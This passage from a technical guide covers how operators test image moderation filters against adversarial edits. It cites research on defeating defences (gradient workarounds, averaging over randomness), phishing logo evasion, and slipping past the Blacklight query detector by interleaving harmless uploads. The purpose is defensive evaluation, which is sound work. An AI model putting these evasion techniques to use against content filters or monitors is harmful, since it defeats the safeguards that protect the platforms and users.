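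Step 2 separates the effect of the manipulation from ordinary errors. Alecci and colleagues did this by using each service's own answer as the baseline instead of a dataset's labels. The operator still has to report the ordinary errors. OpenAI's service flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes in that study, so the attack success rate for memes does not cover the other 10,268.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the strength tested. When Alecci and colleagues raised the strength step by step without a similarity limit, random noise eventually got every pornographic image past OpenAI's service, and random black and white dots got 99.6% past. The classification of the median image changed from unsafe to safe at about 40% of the maximum strength. Recording the weakest setting that works on each image is more informative than a single success rate, and shows whether a new defence forces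 attackers to damage their pictures more.

Some of those images were probably unrecognisable by the end, which is why step 4 needs people. The operator can show each edited picture to several people who have not seen the original, for as long as a moderator would look at it, and ask what it contains. A similarity score can't replace them, because changing one digit on a price tag barely affects the score but changes the meaning. For hidden text, the operator can count how many people notice the words.

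The sample size needed depends on what the operator wants to measure. Alecci and colleagues calculated that about 665 images would give a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, and rounded up to 1,000. That is enough for a success rate of 30% or 40%, but a 5-point margin is too wide for a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if a test on 10,000 clean images produces only ten false alarms, the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.18%, or roughly 540 to 1,840 false alarms a day. Similarly, if a check catches 95 of 100 manipulated images, its true detection rate could be from 89% to 98%.

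These intervals assume that the images are independent. Ten overlays on one photograph are not independent tests, so the operator should count photographs rather than versions. Two of the phishing detectors had no false alarms on 2,500 legitimate pages, but those pages were 25 monthly snapshots of the same 100 websites. If snapshots of a site nearly always get the same answer, the true false-positive rate could still be over 3%, compared with an upper limit of about 0.15% if all 2,500 pages were independent.

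After an update, the operator should run the old and new systems on the same images and list every answer that changed. Twenty new misses and eighteen new catches would leave the detection rate almost unchanged, even though the system would have different weaknesses. A small daily test is sensible for a rented service, because the supplier may not announce updates.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

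A high score on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because the people who made those attacks were not trying to beat it. The frequency check for image-scaling attacks was nearly perfect on such a collection but failed when Quiring and colleagues hid the peaks it relied on.

The same has happened to many defences against computed attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven worked mainly by obscuring the gradients that attackers use, without making the model's answers much more reliable. When a defence compressed or rounded the pixels, Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as if that step did nothing. When it added randomness, they averaged the gradients over many runs. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

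Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks before publication. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen newer defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had come with adaptive tests, but the team still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

The table gives accuracy on attacked images for some of the defences in the two studies.

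| Defence | Earlier test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five image clean-ups, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| Regenerating the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Dropping random pixels and reconstructing them | 35% | 15% |
| Detectors trained on attacked images, at 5% false positives | 30% | 11% |

Researchers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Even an attack designed for the right defence could have the wrong goal. The original attack on the detectors in the last row was designed to raise every detector's score, although it only had to fool the one for the class the model had chosen. An attack may also fail only because the test has a bug. In another paper, the attack program omitted a standard step, and one version of it succeeded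 8.5% of the time, while a similar version succeeded 32% of the time.

Combining defences without testing them strongly can even reduce robustness. The pixel-dropping defence combined with adversarial training reached 32% in the re-test, while adversarial training alone exceeds 40% on the same kind of model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that the cycle of new defences and new attacks continues, and that no defence for deployed multimodal systems yet combines practical robustness with proofs and scalability.

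For handmade manipulations, an adaptive test can be simple. The operator explains the checks to someone who did not design them, gives that person an image editor and a set of weapon photographs, and counts how many photographs get past the checks within one, five and fifty tries. A program can also search opacities, colours and positions, but the person matters more because, as Tramèr and colleagues stress, adaptive attacks can't be fully automated.

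Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If an overlay, a negative and random dots each get a different 10% of images past a filter, the worst single result is 10%, but someone who tries all three gets 30% past. They also ask for claims specific enough to test. A suitable claim here would be that a tester who knows all the rules and has five tries per image gets fewer than 10% of 500 recognisable weapon photographs past the filter, at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the operator changes the filter after the test, the tester has to start again.

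Testers can also cover the gun with a fully opaque patch, which takes almost no extra work. The detection rate should fall sharply because the gun is hidden. If it stays high, the model is probably responding to a holster or to the patch itself, and the results for fainter layers are misleading too.

### Do real attackers go to this trouble?

Some researchers think worst-case testing has distorted the field. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that it treats the model as if it stood alone and the attacker had unlimited access, although a real service can log requests, limit them and close accounts. Athalye and colleagues had written that restricting an attacker to fewer than several thousand attempts is not meaningful. That is clearly right for a model that anyone can download, but Eykholt and colleagues have the better argument for an upload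 form that locks an account after twenty rejected pictures.

Most of the evidence on real attackers comes from phishing, where criminals have a financial reason to get past visual filters. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) worked with large companies on three case studies and published 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. According to Eykholt and colleagues, none of these pages used a known computed attack, and the criminals had blurred, cropped and misspelled things instead.

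Ji and colleagues reviewed a larger sample by hand, with 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that look for company logos, visible edits accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. These edits included changed colours, added text, logos merged with other pictures and pages with no logo. Outdated logos accounted for up to 19% of a detector's misses, though attackers may have used them out of laziness rather than to evade detection.

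The remaining pages had logos that looked much like the real ones, and many scored just below the detector's threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be learning to stay under it, and warn against fixed thresholds. This is possible, but every missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and ordinary variation in the logos would also produce a cluster just below it.

Other work supports the same picture. *TraceScope* (2026) found that phishers evade logo detectors with generic "security update" pages that show no logo, and that existing detectors caught at most about 12% of these pages. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also says, of network intrusion, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that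 academics carried out some supposedly real attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would do the same for gain. In a case that was certainly real, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app in 2018 to fool a tax system's face recognition. They modified a phone to feed in the images directly instead of through its camera, which required no knowledge of the model.

This evidence supports spending most of a test budget on simple edits, but it has limits. A computed attack that worked perfectly might leave no trace for a researcher to find, and phishers may differ from people who upload banned pictures. Much of the evidence also predates coding agents that can write and run the search for an attack on behalf of someone with no training.

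Adaptive tests are still needed because attackers can adapt to a defence without using mathematics. For example, some criminals remove logos because detectors look for them.

### Warning signs in daily use

Someone searching for an edit that works usually uploads several versions of the same picture. Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a service could notice this by comparing each request with the previous 50. When protecting an adversarially trained model, a similarity detector called Blacklight stopped 93 of 100 attacks that used gradients and 87 of 100 that used only the model's answers. It stopped fewer attacks on an ordinary model (59 and 76), partly because when an attack succeeds on the first try, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

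An attacker can put harmless images between attempts. With 35 harmless images between attempts, the number of successful attacks rose from 7 to 25 in one comparison and from 13 to 23 in another, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps made success almost certain. But the attacker must then upload dozens of times as many images, so a limit on uploads per account slows the attack. The service should also compare uploads across accounts, because an attacker can open several.

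Blacklight produced no false matches in 117,577 photographs of landmarks. A photo-sharing site will have many false matches, because people repost memes and retry failed uploads. The service should therefore look only for near-copies that follow a rejection. It also needs a looser comparison than one built for tiny changes, because overlays change pixels much more. Comparing contrast-equalised copies would be better.

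Services can also give attackers less information. The email security company Proofpoint once put its model's scores in the headers of messages it scanned, and researchers used them to train a copy of the model and find ways past it. An upload form should return only the decision.

A second warning sign is a rise in disagreement between OCR results, such as text that is detected at one image size but not at another. If this normally happens to 0.5% of uploads, the site has about 5,000 cases a day, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 150. A jump to 5,500 therefore has a cause other than chance, but it may be a software update, so the operator should check the version history before looking for an attacker. The operator should also investigate a sudden fall in alarms, since a check may have stopped working.

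Complaints from a particular group of users can reveal false positives that are not visible in the overall average. Photos from one phone model may trigger the HDR check, and writing in a script that the OCR software reads badly may trigger the text check. If a group uploads 10,000 images a day and the usual false-positive rate is 1%, about 100 alarms a day are normal, so 180 would be unusually high. Many users will leave without complaining, so the operator should also compare each group's alarm rate with the usual rate every week.

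None of these signs measures how many attacks get through. If the site misses 15 manipulated images in every million uploads, a daily review of 1,000 random uploads would find about one every two months. A far more efficient method is to send known manipulated images through the live system every day, marked so that they never appear in public, and count how many the checks catch.

For each upload, the service should log:

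- a fingerprint of the original file, its format, and whether it had an alpha channel or a gain map;
- a fingerprint of the exact pixels that the model received;
- the versions of the decoder, resizer, OCR software and model, and the thresholds in force;
- the scores for each version of the image, and any text found, with its size, position and contrast;
- which check raised an alarm, the moderator's decision and the result of any appeal;
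- the time each step took, and a coded account identifier that links repeated tries.

At two kilobytes per upload, these records take up two gigabytes a day, whereas keeping every original at three megabytes would take three terabytes. The service can keep originals only for flagged uploads and a small random sample, and delete them after a fixed period, which also protects users' privacy. Someone investigating a strange answer then has the file and can reproduce the picture the model received, which isn't possible for the see-through weapons of 2021.
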